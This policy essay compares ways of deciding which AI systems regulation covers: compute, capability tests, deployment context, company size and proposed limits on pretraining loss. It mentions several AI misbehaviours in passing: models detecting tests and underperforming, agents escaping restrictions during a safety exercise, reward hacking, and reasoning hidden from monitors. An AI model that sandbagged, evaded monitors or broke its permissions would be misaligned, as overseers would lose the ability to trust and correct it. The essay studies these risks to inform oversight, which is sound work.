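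Distillation makes it unclear which compute to count. A developer trains a small model to imitate a large one's answers, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. Suppose training took 2 × 10²⁶ operations for the large model and 10²⁴ for the small one. Counted alone, the small model is a hundred times below the American threshold. Aguirre would add the two totals, which puts the small model above the threshold. The FRONTIER Act counts any fine-tuning or other substantial modification of an earlier model, but a small model trained from scratch on a large one's answers isn't obviously a modification of it.

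The Commission's guidelines deal with part of this problem. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a smaller variant of a large general-purpose model still counts as general-purpose, though that alone doesn't put it in the systemic-risk class. Aguirre's method is more thorough but harder to apply. It traces computing back through any AI-written training material to the point where a person significantly changed that material. No developer could check this for billions of web pages.

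The training total excludes the computation a model performs when it is used. On a hacking test that Anterola and colleagues discuss, letting models process 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 10 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Aguirre therefore proposes a second limit, on how fast a system may compute, starting at 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a system would take about four months to reach 10²⁷ operations, his proposed cap on training. A speed limit also restricts how many copies of a model can work together, which a comparison with one person doesn't do.

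### Comparing models with other models

In Europe, compute creates only a presumption, which a developer can contest with evidence about what its model can do. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* gives the standard for that evidence, defining high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" what the most advanced general-purpose models have already shown they can do. The Sanders-Casar summary also uses "match or exceed", but the European standard compares a model with other models, so nobody has to recruit participants or choose a reference human.

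A relative standard, however, could let a model leave the systemic-risk class without becoming any safer. A model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after a rival releases a better one, but it may no longer match the most advanced models, and its developer could then argue that it no longer belongs in the class. The compute presumption partly prevents this, because the total compute used to train a model never falls.

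### Tests of dangerous abilities

A capability trigger depends on what a system can do in tests, whether or not a person could do it. It comes closer to measuring danger than a compute trigger does, since a model that can break into a power company is a threat even if it took little compute to train.

Two releases in April 2026 show what can happen when each company writes its own triggers. Anterola and colleagues compare the models' results on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 had reached "High", the lower of its two cyber thresholds, so it added safeguards and started a restricted-access programme for trusted users. Mythos Preview activated no cyber threshold because Anthropic's policy didn't have one. An earlier version of the policy had left the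 threshold undecided, and Anthropic dropped the category in February. Anthropic could still take precautions, but its policy didn't require any for hacking.

Ten attempts per model are too few to prove that Mythos Preview was better at hacking. Two models that each succeeded 40% of the time would produce a gap at least this wide in about 11% of such comparisons. Both models also averaged 22 steps. Anterola and colleagues judge that both met OpenAI's definition of High, so the companies' policies explain the different consequences better than any difference between the models.

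SB 53 wouldn't have corrected this, because it penalises a developer only for failing to follow its own framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for every large developer's framework.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum, under which a model would need stronger safeguards if it could complete the whole attack even occasionally, with 100 million tokens and a fixed set of tools. They require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, to rule out a single lucky attempt. But the Clopper–Pearson method they specify doesn't rule it out, because one success always puts the lower end above zero. With one success in ten, it is about 0.3%. Requiring the lower end to be above 2% would fix this, since a model would then need two successes in ten.

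The test can also miss an ability. A model that can complete the attack one time in five has an 11% chance of failing all ten attempts. It might also succeed with more tokens or better tools. Testers can confirm an ability by watching the model succeed, but a few failures don't rule one out.

Partial results can give some warning. On the same test, Anthropic's models averaged 11 steps in November 2025 and 16 in February 2026, before any model had completed the attack. A regulator who tracked the number of steps would have seen the threshold approaching.

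Some models can also recognise that they are in a test, perhaps from an invented company name or an unusually tidy network. A model that then holds back will score below its real ability. A model could learn to do this in training without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. Testers can look for signs of holding back by comparing test results with records of real use, or by training the model on the task and seeing whether its score jumps.

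The FRONTIER Act requires developers to report a model that deceives them, unless the deception occurs in an evaluation designed to provoke it. A model that deliberately failed an ordinary hacking test could therefore be reportable, but only if the developer noticed that the failure was deliberate.

Capability triggers also go out of date. Leading models now solve about 93% of Cybench, an older set of hacking problems, so its scores no longer distinguish them. Thresholds written in words have the same problem. In April 2026, Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon covered models that could "significantly help" certain groups of attackers. Anthropic acknowledged that, read literally, this described "many models already", but said that reading didn't fit the risks it had in mind. A company can rewrite its policy when that happens, but a court might have to apply the words as they stand.

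### Uses and permissions

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are a deployment-context trigger. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists high-risk uses such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who can get a loan, along with safety components in transport and surgical robots. A program that rejects job applicants counts as high-risk even if it is much worse at the job than a human recruiter, while a chess program that beats every human player does not.

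Most of these rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them, and none are in force yet. Rules for listed uses such as hiring and education now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The delay is partly because Europe's standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 for the technical standards that developers would follow. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Listing hiring as a regulated use is easier than defining what makes a hiring program safe.

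*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) also explains a narrower definition of a safety component. A system qualifies only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so a feature meant only for convenience or better performance doesn't count. This keeps trivial software out of the rules. But the provider determines the intended purpose, so it has a reason to describe a borderline feature as a convenience.

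A list of high-risk uses works worst for general-purpose models, which have many possible uses, and for deliberate misuse, since someone who uses a chatbot to hack into a bank won't register that use. The EU's list also leaves out AI research inside a laboratory, although a model with access to its developer's code could do a lot of damage there.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, do count AI research as a high-stakes setting, along with military use and critical infrastructure. They start from the setting because researchers don't yet know enough about which abilities and tendencies would lead a system to escape human control. They recommend three checks:

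- **Deployment context:** decide whether the setting is high-stakes, and whether a failure there could spread to other systems.
- **Affordances:** decide which tools and resources the system really needs, and what harm it could do with each one.
- **Permissions:** give it only the authority its task requires.

For example, an AI agent that pays a company's invoices could have access to the ledger and authority to pay existing suppliers up to €1,000 at a time, but no power to add a new supplier. If it misread an invoice or tried to steal, it couldn't do much harm in a single payment, however intelligent it was.

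The advice to restrict AI systems' access is useful because a company can follow it today without measuring anything. But it works only if the restrictions hold, and more than a thousand OpenAI agents broke out of theirs during a safety exercise. Stix and colleagues expect businesses and governments to give AI systems more access as the systems improve, because each restriction makes them less useful. A future system might also persuade its users to grant it more access.

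The risk from a model also depends on who can use it. Anterola and colleagues estimate, using deliberately rough figures, that public access to a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the harm from cyberattacks. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, the developer would have to limit attackers' access to about 1.5% of what they would have if the model were public. The estimate leaves out AI's help to defenders, so the true figure could be much lower, but the estimate still shows why the same model may be acceptable inside a company and not on the open internet.

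### The size of the developer

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also have entity triggers, which depend on a developer's finances. SB 53 applies its heavier duties to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The FRONTIER Act has two financial tiers, both calculated over the previous 36 months.

| Tier in the FRONTIER Act | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
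|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

A company's size is easy to check from its accounts, and a size test puts the most expensive duties on companies that can afford them. The spending test also keeps those duties from falling on a large supermarket chain that trains one model as an experiment.

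But a developer must exceed both amounts to enter a tier. A laboratory that had raised $20 billion from investors and spent half of it on training would avoid the heavier duties until its sales exceeded $50 million. It could be developing a very dangerous model in the meantime. The bill counts the finances of affiliates, which makes it harder to avoid a tier by splitting up a company. However, presumably because of a drafting mistake, it defines an affiliate only by control through an intermediary, so a literal reading might exclude a direct subsidiary.

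### How the alternatives compare

| | Training compute | Capability tests | Deployment context | Company size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known before training? | Yes | No | Often, if the system has one purpose | Yes |
| Tracks harm? | Loosely | Well, for abilities that someone tests | Well for ordinary uses, badly for misuse | Poorly |
| Can developers game it? | Yes, by distilling models | Yes, by testing lightly | Yes, by relabelling a use | Yes, by delaying sales |
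| Does it age? | Quickly | Quickly | Slowly | Fairly slowly |
| Can a court apply it? | Yes, if the law specifies what to count | Yes, if the law names the test and the score | Usually | Easily |

Compute and company size are the easiest to establish before training, but they are poor guides to harm, which depends on what the finished model can do and who can use it. A law that requires permission before training has to rely on an imperfect measure such as compute, because the model can't be tested yet. A law that governs release can use test results, and a law about hiring can regulate hiring directly, without relying on compute or tests.

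New York City let employers decide whether its 2021 law on automated hiring tools applied to them, and very few published the audits that the law requires. A capability trigger is especially vulnerable to this problem if the developer picks the test, runs it and interprets the result. Outside testers are therefore much more important for capability triggers than for triggers based on company size, which auditors already check for other reasons.

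### Four systems and five triggers

Four hypothetical systems differ in compute, capability and deployment. The first is a general-purpose frontier model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and belongs to a very large company. The second is a model that a start-up distilled from the first, using 10²⁴ operations, and whose weights it put online. The third, built by a university laboratory, only designs proteins for viruses, and the fourth drives taxis.

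| System | Human parity | Compute above 10²⁶ | Tests for hacking or weapons ability | EU high-risk use | Large developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Only in listed uses | Yes |
| Distilled model | Probably not | Only if the law adds the large model's total | Yes, if someone tests it | Only in listed uses | No |
| Biology model | Only at its own task | No | Only if the test suits specialised tools | No, if used solely for research | No |
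| Driverless taxi | Yes for driving, no in general | No | No | Yes, mainly through vehicle law | No |

Compute, capability tests and company size would all identify a frontier model. A model distilled from it might be nearly as good at hacking, but the compute and company-size triggers would probably miss it. Anyone could download the distilled model and remove its safeguards, so it could easily do more harm than the original.

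The biology model is even harder to cover. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4. At that ratio, AlphaFold would reach even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations only if GPT-4 had used 10³⁰. The FRONTIER Act would exclude the biology model however much computing it used, because a frontier model must be adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Company thresholds for known weapons wouldn't fit it well either, since they mostly concern help to novices and this model might be useful only to a trained virologist. A ban on general human-level AI wouldn't cover it, although it is far better than any person at the one task that matters.

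The taxi's main danger is on the road, so a rule about driving addresses it directly, and a careful human driver is a sensible comparison. Regulating it requires neither a compute threshold nor a hacking test. The AI Act leaves most of the detailed rules for cars to vehicle-approval law. If the taxi company belonged to a group that also trained frontier models, the FRONTIER Act would regulate those models but not the taxi.

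Capability tests are the only trigger that could identify all three of the other systems as dangerous, but someone would have to run the right test on each. A start-up and a university laboratory are unlikely to do so unless the law requires it, and requiring it of everyone would burden thousands of harmless projects.

### Combining triggers

Legislators can join triggers with "and" or with "or". The FRONTIER Act uses "and" for its heavier duties, so a developer that falls below any one of the compute, revenue and spending thresholds is exempt from them. The AI Act uses "or", so a model above 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to qualify, but the Commission can designate a smaller one with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters and the size and quality of the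 training data, and the Act lets the Commission consider how many people use the model. The Commission could therefore designate the distilled model, which the FRONTIER Act might not cover.

Experts advising California on frontier AI in 2025 recommended that legislators choose a measure to suit the purpose of the rule. They said legislators should use company size if they want to spare small businesses, and tests for the abilities that make misuse possible if they want to prevent misuse. The experts advised against using ordinary measures of company size to decide which developers might be dangerous, because a small firm can build a powerful model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. They thought compute worked best as an easy first filter for finding models that officials should examine more closely. They also wanted regulators to be able to replace a measure, not just adjust its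 threshold.

Using compute as a first filter is good advice for large models, but it misses dangerous models below the threshold. The European power to designate such models is a sensible addition, provided that officials learn about them in time.

Aguirre's design relies less on compute than on three properties. A system has strong autonomy if it can perform complex real-world tasks with little human oversight, or can easily be made to. It has strong generality if it can handle a wide range of tasks, including some its developers didn't train it for. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks.

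| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approved safety and security plan | Guaranteed limits on risk, and a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |
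| RT-4 | Above 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Aguirre would also make developers of RT-3 systems strictly liable for harm unless they can show that the system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. This would give companies a reason to build safer kinds of AI before regulators finish writing detailed rules.

The tiers handle a jagged profile better than a single score because high intelligence can't make up for a lack of autonomy. The distilled model would probably fall in RT-3 alongside the frontier model, since neither autonomy nor generality depends on training compute. But intelligence is still defined by comparison with humans, so someone has to choose the experts and, for a general model, decide what counts as a broad range.

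The tiers also weight all three properties equally, which doesn't fit every danger. The driverless taxi would be in RT-2 because it is autonomous and may match expert drivers, while the virus-design model would be in RT-1 because it is strong only in intelligence. The taxi company would therefore have to register before training, but the virology laboratory would not. Aguirre recognises this problem in a note and suggests that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. That exception is a capability trigger, and a regulator would need a similar one for every narrow skill that is dangerous by itself.

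## Proposals to limit how far AI may exceed people

Aguirre's top tier sets a fixed ceiling on computing. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a ceiling that could rise. They want AI developers to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and to go further only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. Unlike a human-parity trigger, this limit would take effect above human level, so someone would have to measure how far a system exceeds people.

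### What the proposal leaves open

Downes (2026) quotes the proposal's two principles in *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second would require a developer to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and as human abilities grow, in a statement quoted in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

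The proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is sensible when a mistake might be irreversible. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen after a breach. A developer that judges its own safeguards has an obvious incentive to find them sufficient. The superintelligence bills include prison terms, but this proposal has no penalty, so a company that kept to the limit could fall behind one that didn't. OpenAI knows this problem well, since it says its own September pause had "a real competitive cost".

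Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a limit that moves can still hold a company back if someone else can refuse to move it, though so far nobody has that power.

### Loss and perplexity

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ". OpenAI's chief scientist had argued for this measure eight days earlier (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

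A language model reads text as a series of tokens and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability it gave to the token that actually came next at position *i*. Over *n* tokens, the cross-entropy loss is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

and the perplexity is *e*ᴸ. Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.625 and 0.8. Its loss is 0.693 and its perplexity is 2, so on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

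Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, mislabels these losses as perplexity scores. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1.

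Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers promise not to cross a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

There may not be much time to agree on a numerical limit. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, compared with 0.022 a year before. At the new rate, it would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four.

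Loss has advantages as a measure. A developer can calculate it before a model has learned to act as an assistant or agent, and it keeps falling after models have solved every question on an ordinary benchmark. It may also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models of different sizes performed alike if they had the same loss.

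Loss also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a count of training compute does not. 凤凰网 reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which several American laws begin to apply.

### A scale without a human level

The proposed limit is relative to people, but no level of loss corresponds to human ability. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, Shlegeris and colleagues (2022) had people and models predict the next token in web text. People did consistently worse than GPT-2-large and GPT-Neo-1.3B, both in how often their first guess was right and in perplexity. GPT-2-large dates from 2019 and can't hold a sensible conversation. A limit at human-level perplexity would have stopped AI development several years before ChatGPT.

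The comparison is weak evidence about general intelligence. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that the models may have outperformed people because they store more general knowledge, and that a good predictor can still plan badly. People also rarely need to guess exact words. For example, a lawyer can finish a colleague's half-written letter well without using any phrase the colleague would have chosen.

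Testing people on OpenAI's code wouldn't settle the matter either, because the result would depend on who was chosen as the reference human. An engineer who had written the neighbouring files would predict the next line far better than an equally skilled programmer from another company.

A regulator could instead choose the limit based on what models can do at each level of loss, but nobody can predict from loss alone what abilities future models will have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

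The lowest possible loss is also unknown. Some text is impossible to predict, such as the name a programmer picks for a variable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code were 0.65, going from 0.761 to 0.70 would remove 55% of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.40, the same step would remove only 17%. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki lists this uncertainty among the problems with his proposal.

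### What loss misses

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He thanks Pachocki for the data and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He agrees that developers must not let AI improve itself without human oversight, but doubts that a limit on loss would prevent this.

His main objection is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and can greatly improve a model while leaving its pretraining loss unchanged. Kaplan compares loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. 凤凰网 gives these figures:

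| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies' loss figures aren't comparable, because each measures loss on its own text and in its own units. Among OpenAI's models, a limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. A limit has to control the most a model can do, but Kaplan explains that loss roughly indicates only the least it can do (reported in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

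Mowshowitz similarly argues that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, came from later training, because loss barely changed between the two models. On Hendrycks and colleagues' measure of general intelligence, GPT-5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4.

But Kaplan's figures also show why loss is worth tracking. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, and neither model had the extra reasoning training that o1 and o3 received. 凤凰网 gives the loss and score of seven Anthropic models from the second half of 2026 or shortly before, three of them unreleased. From one model to the next, a lower loss went with a higher score in every case but one. The exception was an unreleased model from August, which had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points less. Loss therefore seems to be a good guide to scores while a developer's later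 training stays much the same, and a poor one when that training changes. A limit on loss would give developers a strong reason to change their later training.

### Gaming the number

Developers usually want their models to do well on tests, but a limit on loss would give them a reason to make their models do worse, which is easier. Suppose a developer takes a model with a loss of 0.68, multiplies every probability it gives by 0.9, and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the whole vocabulary. The loss rises by about 0.105, to 0.785, which is worse than GPT-6.2 Astra's. The model's first guess is still the same every time, because loss depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that, for the same reason, choosing the model with the lowest perplexity doesn't always select the most accurate one.

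An auditor with access to the model would quickly spot that trick. Kaplan's examples are harder to spot because a developer could have honest reasons for them, such as changing how learning slows down at the end of pretraining or using a different training objective. Customers don't pay for low loss, so letting it worsen would cost a developer almost nothing. The developer could lower its score on a broad capability index only by selling a worse product or lying about the results.

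Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, so its loss on ordinary English would be very high. In the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) accepts that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but still thinks loss is harder to game than most of the alternatives.

The post mainly objects that even honestly reported losses can mislead, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 760. If one company divides the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.76 and 0.58. If the rule barred losses below 0.70, only the second company would be in breach. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing losses per token without correction would make Anthropic's models appear closer to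 any limit. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* describes a simple way to correct for this by dividing both totals by the same number of tokens. A bigger obstacle is that companies use different test texts. They would need a shared sample that none of them had trained on, so an outside body would probably have to keep it secret.

### More reinforcement learning

Kaplan also argues that a cap on pretraining could make AI less safe. A developer that reached the cap could take a smaller, cheaper model and train it much harder with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, so the model may learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and 凤凰网 reports that faulty ones have contributed to some of its recent alignment incidents.

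As evidence, Kaplan gives misbehaviour scores for four models that went through later training together. From smallest to largest, they scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, where lower is better. This fits the idea that stronger pretraining helps a model learn good behaviour, but four models from one company are weak evidence. The largest model was also the most aware that it might be in a test, which may be the only reason it behaved better. The scores also don't show what would happen if a developer trained a small model unusually hard, which is the case Kaplan is worried about.

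OpenAI has the opposite worry. It found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors with less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve as well. Neither company has shown which danger is greater. A limit that covered only pretraining would reduce the risk that worries OpenAI but might increase the one that worries Anthropic.

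### Combining the measures

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures:

- a general capability score taken after all training
- direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors
- the extent to which AI is speeding up AI research, and how much of that work still involves people

Outside evaluators based inside each company would check the results, including on models that the public can't use. Both companies have committed to hosting such evaluators.

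This would close the largest gap, since o3's capability score would have counted even though its loss had hardly changed. But a score of 186 on the index, like a loss of 0.70, isn't "relative to people" unless people take the same tests, and they have probably fallen too far behind on many of them for the comparison to be useful.

Larsen and colleagues judge that a simple loss limit would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing development. Zach Stein-Perlman gives one reason in a reply to the LessWrong post. If developers stop training stronger models but continue their research, better algorithms accumulate, and capability could jump as soon as the limit rises or someone steals the methods. He would rather restrict computing or delay the use of new models. Anthropic has adopted such a delay. Landymore reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on the same day as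 OpenAI's proposal that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Fourteen days is enough to run tests, but not to solve any serious problem they reveal.

### A limit based on what people can check

A limit could depend on human oversight instead of a model's score. Constantin reports that OpenAI already wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Developers would then have to stop and check when a model reached a set loss, and could continue only if oversight was good enough. This would suit the stated aim much better, because the limit would rise when people got better tools for supervising AI and fall if they lost the skills they needed.

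Testers could measure how often supervisors miss an AI system's harmful actions by planting some among its ordinary ones. Supervisors would have to catch all of about 300 planted actions to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 1%, according to the formula Kalra and Paddock used for road deaths.

Human supervision may be inadequate even if supervisors catch almost every harmful action. Suppose a company's AI agents take a million actions a day and one in 100,000 is harmful. Supervisors who catch 99% of the harmful actions would still miss one every ten days on average. If their software also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless actions, they would have about 1,000 false alarms a day to investigate. A test that didn't reproduce this workload would make supervision look better than it is.

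Planted actions also need to be as hard to find as the actions of a model that is trying to hide them. Testers could instruct a model to evade its monitors, as Kaplan proposes, but a model that recognises the test may not try its hardest. If another AI system does most of the monitoring, testers need to check that system against cases where people already know the answer.

Evidence about models that don't exist yet is the hardest to get. A developer deciding whether to cross a limit can test supervision only on the models it already has, but it could measure how the share of planted actions that supervisors catch changes from one model to the next. If they caught 99% of planted actions by one model, 97% by its successor and 90% by the one after that, the developer should stop, whatever it would lose by stopping. A steady 99% would be encouraging, but a new ability could still make the next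 model harder to supervise. The developer could reduce that risk by training the next model in isolation and repeating the tests before giving it any real work.

Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to continue. If he is right, a limit based on oversight would become a long pause. Altman and Brockman seem to accept this in principle, since they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. But unless an outside body can say no, OpenAI would decide for itself when the evidence was good enough.
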